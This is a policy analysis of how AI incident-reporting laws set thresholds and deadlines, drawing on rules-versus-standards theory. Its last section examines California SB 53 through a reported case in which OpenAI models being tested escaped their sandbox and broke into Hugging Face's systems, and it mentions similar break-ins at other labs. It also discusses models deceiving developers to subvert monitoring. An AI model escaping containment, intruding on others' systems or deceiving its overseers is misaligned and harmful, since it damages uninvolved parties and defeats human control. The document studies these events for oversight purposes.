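# Fixed deadlines or flexible standards for mandatory AI incident reporting

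## What an incident-reporting duty consists of, and which AI duties exist

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority that an AI system has caused serious harm, or has behaved in a way that could lead to it. Until recently, this was voluntary. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 required it of some companies, and California, New York and Illinois passed their own laws in 2025 and 2026. Airlines, medical device makers and companies that lose customers' data have had to file similar reports for much longer.

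The number of known AI incidents has been rising. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites 362 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, and warns that such collections indicate a trend but are far from complete.

The drafter of a reporting law has to decide which events count and how soon a report is due. The drafter can set both as numbers, such as 50 deaths and 15 days, or use terms like "serious" and "without undue delay". The company then has to interpret those terms in each case, followed by a regulator and perhaps eventually a judge.

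Lawyers call a command a rule if its content is fixed in advance, as in "within 72 hours." A standard, such as "without undue delay," gets its content only when somebody applies it to the facts, so nobody can say how many hours it allows until there is an incident. A rule doesn't have to contain a number, and "report every death" is an example of one that doesn't.

The threshold (some authors call it the trigger) is the test that decides whether a company has to report an event. The clock is the period within which the report is due, together with the event that starts it. Either can be a rule or a standard, which gives four combinations, and current law has an example of each:

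- Both fixed. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers AI systems in sensitive uses, which the Act calls high-risk. If a person dies, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) has at most ten days to report. It may take judgment to decide whether the system caused the death, but not to decide whether somebody died.
- Open threshold, fixed clock. California gives developers 15 days to report, among other things, a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased risk", in the summary by Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*.
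- Fixed threshold, open clock. India's 2026 rules for online intermediaries require a report where material involves an offence that another statute already makes reportable. They set no period for it, as Schwab and colleagues note.
- Both open. Article 55 of the EU AI Act obliges the providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" and to do so "without undue delay".

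### The four elements of a working duty

Schwab and colleagues, who work at two AI policy organisations, Arcadia Impact and The Future Society, break a reporting duty into four elements: an addressee (the body that receives the report), a trigger, a period, and a consequence if the company does not report. They argue that nobody can enforce a duty in practice if it lacks any of these. Their example of a complete duty, from outside AI, is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which names an authority, sets a 72-hour deadline and attaches fines to a failure to notify. Drawing on earlier research by Gomez and colleagues, they add that the elements have an order, since a drafter cannot write a usable trigger before deciding which events count.

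The study's main contribution is a count of the operative provisions on incident reporting in 101 laws, bills, guidelines and strategies from twenty jurisdictions, as they stood on 30 July 2026. All twenty regulate AI but host no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models), so the sample includes the EU, India, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom but not the United States or China. Of the 27 provisions found, six set a defined deadline and 19 state no consequence for failing to report.

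Six of the 27 provisions set fixed deadlines, and all six come from India, Brazil or the EU. Two are six-hour limits in guidelines from CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team. One is a 72-hour limit in a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts. The other three are from the EU: the day counts in Article 73, the same day counts for a group of providers who report to the EU's AI Office instead of to national authorities, and the schedule in the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The remaining provisions use words such as "promptly" or "timely", adopt the timing of an older regime, leave timing to later rules, or do not mention time. Only Article 73, its extension to the AI Office and the Brazilian resolution state both a time limit and a consequence.

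The figure of 27 overstates how many duties exist, because it includes recommendations and six commitments by governments to build reporting systems that do not operate yet. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions have no provision of this kind, and France and Germany have only what EU law gives them. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty now in force for providers to report a serious AI incident. They also found no binding duty to report near misses (events that could have caused reportable harm but did not). That finding deserves less weight than the others, because their coding scheme excluded duties triggered only by events without serious harm and so could have missed some near-miss duties.

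Schwab and colleagues also write that a duty with no stated period "has no point at which it can be ...". They apply this to duties with open wording such as "without undue delay" as well as to those that don't mention timing at all. They therefore count Article 55 as an incomplete duty, even though the AI Act backs it with fines.

A company that knew of a serious incident and kept quiet about it for six months would have broken a duty to report without undue delay on any sensible reading. But such a duty sets no point after which a report is automatically late. To enforce a 72-hour limit, a regulator has to prove when the clock started and when the report arrived. To prove "undue" delay, it also has to show what the company could reasonably have done in between, and the company will have its own account of that. The difference matters more when penalties grow with time. A bill now before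 the US Congress would count each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, and a prosecutor can't count the late days without establishing when the first one was.

The claim is more accurate for India's intermediary rules. Under these rules, an intermediary that fails to act loses its legal protection from liability for what users post, but the reporting duty sets no fixed deadline for acting.

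Article 73 combines a fixed deadline with a flexible standard. Its main period of 15 days is an outer limit, and the provider must report "immediately" once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that establishes the link on day three but files on day 15 has met the deadline but may still have broken the law by not reporting immediately.

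### The duties in force and on the way

The US state laws share most of their vocabulary. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers, defined as those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report "critical safety incidents". Under the statutory text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, they have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act has the same definitions, according to Gluck, but a 72-hour deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois became the third state when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*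 (2026), which also describes a 72-hour deadline.

At the federal level there is only a bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create a duty to report to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. It has sponsors from both parties, but in early September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, listed no action after its referral to two House committees on 23 July. The bill could also affect how developers comply with state laws, because California and New York both let their agencies designate a federal reporting regime that is equivalent or stricter, and a developer can then comply with the state law by complying with the federal one. A 72-hour deadline would easily satisfy California's requirement on timing.

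The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, left that date unchanged but postponed the provisions that make a system high-risk. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Since Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, it has nothing to apply to before then. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, likewise gives the two later dates as the start of the reporting duty. Systems already on the market by those dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use.

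For now, the EU duty in operation is the one that sets no numerical deadline. The chapter on general-purpose models, which contains Article 55, has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report of an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, but that future incidents may fall outside it. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

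The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that explains how signatories can meet Article 55, sets numerical deadlines. The Commission treats the code as a practical compliance tool, but signing it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies. Under the Act, only formal technical standards can create that presumption.

| Duty | Addressee | Threshold | Period | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
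|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation, large frontier developers only | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident, same definition as California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, large frontier developers only | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
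| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | Critical safety incident, close to California's definition | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Civil penalties | Law since July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some providers | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or critical-infrastructure disruption | Fines; up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover where the AI Office supervises | No practical effect until December 2027 |
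| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that carries systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office | Serious incident, as under Article 55 | Staged schedule of fixed periods | None of its own | Voluntary |
| US FRONTIER bill | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Critical safety incident, wider than California's definition | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation, each day separate | Bill, in House committees when last recorded |
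| India, CERT-In guidelines | CERT-In | Cyber incident, including AI-assisted exploitation | 6 hours | None stated | Guidance on an existing duty |
| Korea, financial-sector guidelines | Financial supervisor | AI incident that may escalate into systemic risk | "Immediately" | None | Voluntary |

In California and New York, every frontier developer has to report, but the attorney general can seek penalties only from those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a smaller frontier developer, the duty has an addressee, a threshold and a precise deadline, but lacks the fourth element, a penalty. The FRONTIER bill's penalty would cover any frontier developer. The bill would also widen the threshold by counting unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) even if no death or injury results. California counts such access only if it results in death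 or injury.

India and Korea also differ from the rest of the table in that neither built a channel for AI incidents. India's CERT-In added AI-assisted exploitation to the events that trigger an existing duty to report cyber incidents, and Korea's financial supervisor added AI incidents to the system through which banks and insurers already report problems. Korea's general AI statute imposes binding duties on developers but creates no reporting channel. Using an existing channel makes sense because the regulator already has powers over the firms, and the firms know where to report.

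The drawback of using an existing reporting channel is that it usually keeps its old trigger. An AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and moves no suspicious money may not have to be reported, however bad it is. Schwab and colleagues show that the trigger can be changed. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority uses an existing channel but rewrote the trigger so that financial firms must file a report when suspicion arises from the use of deepfakes or generative AI.

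### What reporting is for

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists the aims of Article 73 as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. The European Commission's draft guidance itself (2025) adds that reports let the authorities take corrective measures in time. The laws in the table have roughly four purposes (emergency response, learning across firms, accountability, and evidence for later law), and the best design is not the same for all of them.

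Speed matters most for emergency response. The 24-hour duties in the US laws serve this purpose, and in California and New York the report goes to whichever police or public safety agency can respond to the danger. Responders don't need a causal analysis at that point. A narrow reporting threshold also helps, because an agency that receives many trivial reports will be slow to act on a serious one.

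For companies to learn from each other's failures, reports have to explain why the failures happened, which takes weeks to find out, and the reporting threshold has to be wide enough to include events that ended well. California requires a report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. It does not require the report to give causes or say what the company changed afterwards. The state will publish an anonymised summary of the incidents each year, starting in 2027, but the summary can only include what companies reported. Article 73, by contrast, requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

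To hold someone accountable, a regulator must be able to prove that they broke a duty, which is easier when thresholds and deadlines are fixed. It also helps if reports go to a body that can punish violations. Illinois went furthest in this respect by sending reports to the attorney general, who can also sue over violations.

Incident reports also provide evidence for later law, over a longer period. From 2028, New York's office must send the governor and legislature a yearly report that includes any changes to the Act it recommends, and the FRONTIER bill would have the Under Secretary report similarly to Congress and the President. Yearly incident counts are comparable only if companies count the same events each year. If each company interprets the reporting threshold for itself, the count could rise just because a company's legal advice changed.

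Some of these conflicts look manageable. A law can require a short notice within a day and a fuller account later, and Article 73 already allows an incomplete first report. The conflict between accountability and learning seems harder to resolve, because the same report serves both. A company that expects its report to be used as evidence against it has a reason to write as little as possible, or to decide that the event fell just below the reporting threshold. India is the only jurisdiction in the mapping study that treats the absence of a penalty as a deliberate choice. Its guidelines propose a national incident database where reports carry no threat of punishment, and a committee on AI in finance recommended "a tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage timely reporting. California offers companies some protection by exempting the reports from its public records law, but it keeps the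 penalty for failing to report. The exemption may make companies more candid with the state, but it does little for the public trust that the European Commission hopes to gain.

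## Rules and standards in legal and economic theory

Legislators choose between rules and standards in every field of law, from speed limits to mergers. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that the cost of working out what the law requires falls mostly on the legislature under a rule and mostly on the people who obey and enforce the law under a standard.

### When a rule is worth writing

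Rules usually cost more to write. To define "serious" with a number, a legislature has to find out how incidents happen and how much harm they do, and then agree on the number. Standards cost more to use, because each company pays for advice about what the standard probably means and each official who enforces it has to settle the question again. The legislature pays for drafting once, while the cost of use recurs, so the choice between a rule and a standard depends on how often people have to apply the law.

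Write R for the cost of drafting the rule and S for the cost of drafting the standard, r and s for the cost of applying each of them once, and n for the number of times that anybody applies the law. The rule then costs R + nr in total and the standard costs S + ns. As long as the rule is easier to apply (r is smaller than s), it is the cheaper of the two when

n > (R − S) / (s − r)

In words, the number of applications has to exceed the extra drafting cost divided by the saving per application.

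This example compares two reporting duties, using invented figures. One requires companies to report the loss of customers' personal data, which happens thousands of times a year in much the same way. The other requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models, which happens rarely and differently each time. A single definition can't cover such varied AI incidents, so in this example the drafter has to study ten kinds of incident and spend $300,000 on each.

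| Invented figures | Loss of personal data | Dangerous model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of writing a rule | $2 million | $3 million |
| Cost of one decision under a standard | $6,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of one decision under a rule | $1,000 | $25,000 |
| Saving per decision | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Decisions needed to recover the extra cost | 400 | 200 |
| Decisions per year | 3,000 | 20 |
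| Time to recover the extra cost | About seven weeks | Ten years |

Each of the ten definitions costs $300,000 and covers only about two incidents a year, so it would take about ten years to recover its cost. A list of dangerous model behaviour written in 2026 is unlikely to still be right in 2036. The recovery is slow as much because the incidents vary as because they are rare. If all twenty incidents were of one kind, one definition would be enough, and it would recover its cost in a year.

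The result depends on what n counts, though. A developer applies the threshold each time its staff consider whether they must report an odd event, including when they decide they needn't. If staff dismiss 50 events for every one they report, that adds a thousand decisions a year. If a clear definition saves $1,000 on each of those, the rule saves $1.3 million a year instead of $300,000 and pays for itself in a little over two years. So the argument that AI incidents are too rare for rules depends partly on the ratio of dismissed to reported events, which developers are best placed to know.

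The model also has different implications for the threshold and the deadline. Writing "72 hours" takes hardly more effort than writing "promptly", at least if the legislature copies the number from another statute, and it spares everyone who later applies the law from working out what "promptly" requires. Because the extra drafting effort is so small, a handful of reports is enough to justify the rule. Finding the right number would take more work, since it depends on what a regulator can do with an early report. California and New York chose very different limits for the same class of events.

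Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to learn what a law requires when it is easy to find out, so their conduct is more likely to match a rule than whatever a court later decides a standard required. In an AI company, the person who has to find out may be an engineer on call at the weekend. That engineer can apply "report any death" without help but probably needs a lawyer to interpret "serious".

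Standards can become more like rules with use. Once a court has decided that nine days was undue delay, the next company has a fair idea of how long it can wait before reporting, and the cost of applying the standard falls. Kaplow (1997) therefore treats precedent as part of the same subject in *General Characteristics of Rules*. But a standard only becomes clearer this way if somebody decides cases and publishes the decisions.

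### What a fixed line gets wrong

A rule is under-inclusive when it misses cases that the law's purpose requires it to cover, and over-inclusive when it covers cases that the purpose does not require. A duty to report any AI incident that kills at least 50 people doesn't cover one that kills 49, or a failure that would have killed thousands if an engineer hadn't noticed it. A duty to report all unauthorised access to model weights covers an employee who accidentally opens a folder containing a model retired two years ago.

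Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, counted such errors among the costs of precision, to be weighed against its savings in enforcement and litigation. Kaplow thought that this way of comparing rules with standards conflates when the law gets its content with how detailed that content is. A legislature can write a very detailed rule, and a judge can apply a standard crudely. Many of the errors that people blame on rules therefore come from simple rules.

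Detailed rules have drawbacks too, which Diver illustrated in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) with a US regulation of the time that grounded airline pilots at 60. He compared it with a standard that would ground any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident" and with tables that would combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other measurements. He judged each version by its transparency (whether its words have a clear and shared meaning), accessibility (whether people can apply it without much effort) and congruence (whether its results match the policy's aim).

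The rule that grounds pilots on their sixtieth birthday is clear, but it excludes many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. The "unreasonable risk" version is short and seems to fit the aim, but people will interpret it in widely different ways. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they would take a great deal of work. Adding exceptions to the birthday rule doesn't solve its problem, because a regulator who lets fit sixty-year-olds fly has to define "fit" and faces the same choice again. Diver was also sceptical of laws that list the factors to consider, because such a list adds little unless the drafter explains what each factor means and how much weight it carries.

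Diver described a way to measure the three qualities by giving a set of hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who will have to use a rule. The share of answers that match what the drafter wanted measures congruence, the extent to which people agree with each other measures transparency, and the time they take measures accessibility. He considered this an expensive and imperfect proxy. It looks affordable for an AI reporting threshold, since a fairly small group of safety staff and compliance lawyers will apply the threshold, and a legislature could run the exercise before the law takes effect.

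Diver pointed out that vague wording also ends up over- and under-inclusive, because people misapply it. More precise wording replaces mistakes by the people who apply the law with mistakes by the people who wrote it. For a reporting duty, it matters a lot whose mistakes are easier to find. Anyone can see a gap in the text, and the legislature can close it by amendment. If a company wrongly decides that an event wasn't "serious", and nobody else knows about it, the mistake may never be discovered.

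Diver expected lawmakers to use highly transparent rules where compliance is the main concern and offences are easy to conceal, such as overfishing or transporting hazardous chemicals unsafely. Failing to report an incident that only the company knows about is at least as easy to conceal. He also expected bodies with many members to prefer open wording, because members can agree on it even when they disagree about the specifics. Some of the vagueness in AI laws may come from this need for agreement more than from anything particular to AI.

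Diver and Kaplow treat a rule's wrong results as a cost. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, asked why anyone should follow a rule that gives the wrong result. If officials set a rule aside whenever they think it does so, they are deciding each case on its merits and the rule does not constrain them. Schauer considered the usual arguments from certainty and predictability overstated, and focused on how rules allocate power. An official who must follow a rule even when it looks mistaken has lost the power to decide whether it is mistaken. In the legal systems he described, rules bind officials only presumptively, so a strong enough reason can still override them.

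Applied to incident reports, Schauer's argument implies that the wording of the requirement determines who decides which incidents matter. If the law says "report any death", the legislature has already decided that deaths matter, whereas "report serious incidents" leaves the developer to decide first which incidents are serious. The developer's decision is final if nobody checks it.

The arguments above assume that detailed rules are clear. Braithwaite (2002) argued in *Rules and Principles* that in some fields they are less clear than principles, which are broad commands close to what Kaplow calls standards. Rules give more certainty when conduct is simple and stable and no large sums depend on it, but principles can give more when conduct is complex and changing and large economic interests are at stake. In tax, for example, advisers might find a transaction just outside a rule, and the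 legislature might add another rule to catch it. After twenty such rounds, nobody would be able to say with confidence which rules apply to a new transaction, while a general ban on artificial schemes would have been fairly easy to understand.

Frontier AI fits Braithwaite's description of a complex, changing and expensive field about as well as any industry, but it is less obvious that incident reporting does. A company can restructure a transaction to escape a tax rule, but it can't change the fact that someone has died. It can still choose how to describe an event and how hard to investigate it. If the law requires reports of behaviour that only the company's own tests reveal, the company can also run fewer of those tests. Braithwaite's thesis therefore applies more strongly to thresholds about model behaviour than to thresholds about physical harm.

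### How uncertainty changes conduct

A standard leaves a company unsure exactly what the law requires. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that this uncertainty can lead the company to do too little or too much to comply, even if it is indifferent to risk.

In their model a company chooses some level of conduct, x, that benefits it and harms others. For a reporting duty, x could be the number of days it waits. The benefit to the company is B(x) and the harm to others is L(x). The best level for society, x\*, is the one at which another day would add as much harm as benefit. The company doesn't know how long a court will allow, only how likely each possible limit is. F(x) stands for the chance that the limit turns out to be shorter than x, in which case the company is liable and pays for the whole harm. Its expected gain is B(x) − F(x)L(x).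 If it is already at x\*, a little more delay changes that gain at the rate

[1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) L(x\*)

where the primes mark how fast a quantity rises as x rises. If the result is positive, the company waits too long, and if it is negative, the company reports sooner than is worthwhile.

The expression contains two opposing incentives. Because the company may escape liability, it bears only part of the extra harm that delay causes, which encourages it to wait. But reporting sooner also makes it less likely to pay anything at all, which encourages it to hurry. Calfee and Craswell noted that older work on deterrence typically left out the second incentive, apparently because it assumed that the chance of punishment depended on the amount of policing and not on how bad the conduct was.

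Companies may over-comply or under-comply even when the possible legal limits are spread evenly around the best one, so that a court is as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Over-compliance is then quite likely, and more so if companies are averse to risk. Under-compliance is most likely where the best conduct brings the expected harm close to zero. But if liable companies pay only for the harm beyond what the law allows, the pressure to hurry disappears and uncertainty can only produce under-compliance.

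Penalties in the AI reporting laws are mostly capped sums that don't depend on the harm a late report does. Calfee and Craswell's formula for a flat fine, K, is simpler: L′(x\*) − K F′(x\*). Suppose, with invented figures, that each day of delay does $20,000 of expected harm and the fine is $1 million. If one more day raises the chance of the fine by two percentage points, the expected fine rises by $20,000, which matches the harm, and the company reports at the right time. If the chance rises by five points, the expected fine rises by $50,000 and the company reports too early, perhaps before it knows what happened. If the chance rises by half a point, the expected fine rises by only $5,000 and the company reports too late. A company that expects the same 40% chance of a fine on day 3 and day 30 doesn't reduce its expected fine by reporting sooner.

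F can include both the chance of getting caught and doubt about what the law requires. A numerical deadline removes most of that doubt but doesn't make the company any more likely to get caught. If regulators have no way of learning about an event, waiting another day adds almost nothing to the company's expected penalty, however the rule is worded.

Whether to report at all is a yes-or-no choice, so deterrence depends on how much more likely a company is to be fined if it stays silent than if it reports. A company that reports may still be fined for the incident itself. If silence carries a 10% chance of a given fine and reporting carries a 5% chance of the same fine, the fine must be twenty times the harm caused by silence to deter silence. If reporting carried no risk of a fine, ten times would be enough.

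The size of these distortions is hard to know. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that when the law becomes less certain, a company gains little by adjusting its conduct slightly but loses directly from the greater chance that the regulator will disapprove. This would explain why large, well-advised companies lobby for clarity and will accept a less favourable rule to get it. If so, AI developers who ask for fixed thresholds may not be asking for lenient ones.

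Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, finds that uncertainty about the line between legal and illegal conduct has a positive overall effect on welfare, even though firms on the legal side run a greater risk of conviction than they would with a known line. Uncertainty could have a similar effect on incident reporting. A developer that knows the exact threshold can see what it can safely leave out, while one that is unsure of the threshold has a reason to report events slightly below it, perhaps including some near misses. But uncertainty also gives the developer an excuse to leave out events slightly above the threshold.

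### Which form suits AI incidents

Under Kaplow's model, AI incidents seem well suited to a standard. They are rare compared with data breaches, they differ from each other, and the systems that cause them change every few months. A drafter who lists reportable events in 2026 can include only known failures, but a reporting law is partly meant to find unknown ones. The developer will know far more about an incident than any legislature could in advance, and a word like "serious" lets it use that knowledge. The word also sets no exact threshold for a company to stay just below, so a cautious lawyer may well advise reporting when unsure. If the regulator answers questions and publishes examples, companies could come to agree on what the word covers.

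The case for a rule starts from the fact that courts seldom see a company's decision not to report an incident. A standard is supposed to get its content from someone who judges the conduct afterwards. Unlike speeding on a public road, a developer's decision that an incident was not "serious" leaves nothing for outsiders to notice. The developer has an interest in silence, and it often has to decide within hours, with only some of the facts. Without review, no precedent develops, and the standard continues to mean whatever each company's lawyers take it to mean. A crude rule, such as a duty to report every death or every escape of a model from its test environment, would miss some important events, but the gaps would be public and the legislature could close them.

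Much of this disagreement is about how well a regulator can review developers' reporting decisions. If it regularly read their internal incident logs, including the events they had decided not to report, it could correct bad readings of "serious" and publish good ones, and the case against a standard would be much weaker. Without that access, the case for a rule seems stronger for any threshold that rests on facts that are hard to dispute. There are fewer such thresholds than one would like. Even a duty to report deaths requires someone to judge whether the AI system caused the death, so a rule sometimes only changes what has to be judged.

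The deadline leaves less to argue about. A fixed outer limit is easy to write, and a law that accepts an incomplete first report, as Article 73 does, still leaves time to investigate. But a fixed limit also needs a test for when it starts, and a test such as "reasonable belief" brings back some of the uncertainty.

The two arguments lead to different expectations about what happens when such laws operate:

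| Evidence | If the case for standards is right | If the case for rules is right |
|---|---|---|
| The first incidents under a new law | Important events fall outside fixed definitions, and open wording covers them | Companies dispute whether open wording covers an event, and treat similar events differently |
| Reports under an open threshold | Cautious companies report borderline events | Companies report little beyond what outsiders already know |
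| A number replaces an open-ended clock | Reports come a little faster but say less and need more correction | Delays shorten, and many reports arrive close to the limit |
| Events close to a fixed threshold | Companies describe or investigate them so that they fall just outside | Few events move, because the facts are hard to dispute |
| The law after several years | Companies share an understanding of the open terms, while fixed lists need frequent amendment | Open terms stay in dispute until the regulator adds numbers or categories |

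Calfee and Craswell's result also predicts that if reporting barely changes a company's chance of a penalty, making the duty more fixed or more flexible should make little difference, which is awkward for advocates of both. Reports should then increase only where outsiders can discover the event or where reporting becomes safer for the company. Where discovery is likely and the fine is large, a vague duty should often lead companies to report early and to report trivial events, while a fixed deadline should lead them to report just before it expires.

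## The threshold: which events must be reported

California's reporting duty had applied for less than seven months when OpenAI disclosed, in July 2026, that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. A state official later told legislators that the event fell short of the law's threshold. The discussion that day centred on the part of the law's definition that requires more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, but another part sets no minimum harm.

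### California's definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events, which lawyers would call the limbs of the definition:

- Weight theft: somebody accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- Catastrophe: harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
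- Loss of control: loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

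| Limb | Fixed part | Part left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Death or bodily injury | Whether the theft led to the injury |
| Catastrophe | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in a single incident | Whether the risk was foreseeable and material, and how much the model contributed |
| Loss of control | Death or bodily injury | What counts as losing control, which the law does not define |
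| Deception | None | What counts as deception, what an evaluation was designed to elicit, and whether catastrophic risk has materially increased |

The 50-person and $1 billion thresholds don't apply to weight theft or loss of control, where a single injury, even a minor one, is enough. If a model escapes its developer's control and a technician breaks a finger as a result, the developer must report it. If the escaped model causes $900 million in damage but hurts nobody, the incident meets neither the loss-of-control test nor the catastrophe test.

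The injury conditions were added late. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary from the time, notes that new amendments had limited weight theft and loss of control to cases that result in death or bodily injury. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis dated less than three weeks before the governor signed the bill, lists this among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. But lawmakers also broadened the bill by lowering the death toll that defines a catastrophe, which the committee's analysis of an earlier version gives as 100.

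The result fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. The law's opening findings list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers of advanced AI, and they justify incident reporting as a way to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". An emerging risk has usually not injured anyone yet, so the two limbs that require an injury are too narrow for that purpose.

### The first test

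Hugging Face announced in mid-July that an automated attacker had breached its systems. Days later, OpenAI said the attacker was a group of its own models that had escaped an internal test of their hacking ability. Nobody reported an injury. OpenAI's witness at the later hearing said the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data.

Two committees of the California Assembly discussed the matter on 10 August (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state had received any reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, replied that his office was working with the companies but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

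Snow did not say which threshold he meant. Bauer-Kahan then listed the requirements as she understood them: the amount of computing power, the money involved, injury or death to 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. Neither mentioned deception in that exchange. The briefing for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), had also left it out, describing a duty to report incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

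Computing power may be the explanation, though Snow didn't give it as the reason. SB 53 requires reports only about frontier models and encourages them for models trained with less computing power. Bauer-Kahan said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying now. Anthropic had found three similar break-ins in its own test records, and its witness said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. If OpenAI's models weren't frontier models either, none of the four limbs would apply, however serious the event.

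OpenAI's witness declined to classify the event until the company had finished its investigation. He said that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings, and that relevant factors include whether a model is pursuing the objective it was given and whether humans could contain it.

The Office of Emergency Services later defended the law in a statement to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson said SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI ...". This is fair as a general point, since AI companies suffer ordinary data breaches too.

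But this event differed from an ordinary breach at an AI company. Snow himself had told the legislators that it was unlike the usual cyber threats because no human directed the intrusion, and the companies that built the systems were training or testing them. He called the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases the first publicly confirmed ones in which frontier models had autonomously compromised the live systems of uninvolved parties. The spokesperson's reason is not enough to justify excluding such cases from a law about frontier AI safety.

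Snow also acknowledged that the state knew of these incidents because the companies had chosen to disclose them. Voluntary disclosure isn't a dependable substitute for a duty to report. According to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, which nobody had disclosed and SB 53 did not cover either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

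### Whether the deception limb applied

Press accounts gave a second reason the law did not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local likewise wrote that reportable incidents are those that happen outside an evaluation.

The statute's exclusion is much narrower than that. It appears only in the clause on deception, so a developer would still have to report a loss of control that injured someone during a test. It also covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. By KQED's own account, OpenAI's test measured how good the models were at hacking.

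The exclusion probably exists because developers deliberately test whether their models will deceive them. Without it, developers would have to consider filing a report every time a test elicited deception, which would give them a reason to run fewer of these tests. A model that conceals its actions during a test of something else is a different case, because the developer wasn't trying to elicit concealment.

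In a hacking test, a model is supposed to defeat security controls, so OpenAI could reply that getting past OpenAI's own controls was a version of what the test was designed to elicit.

That argument looks weak, because breaking into a target is a different thing from deceiving the people who run the test.

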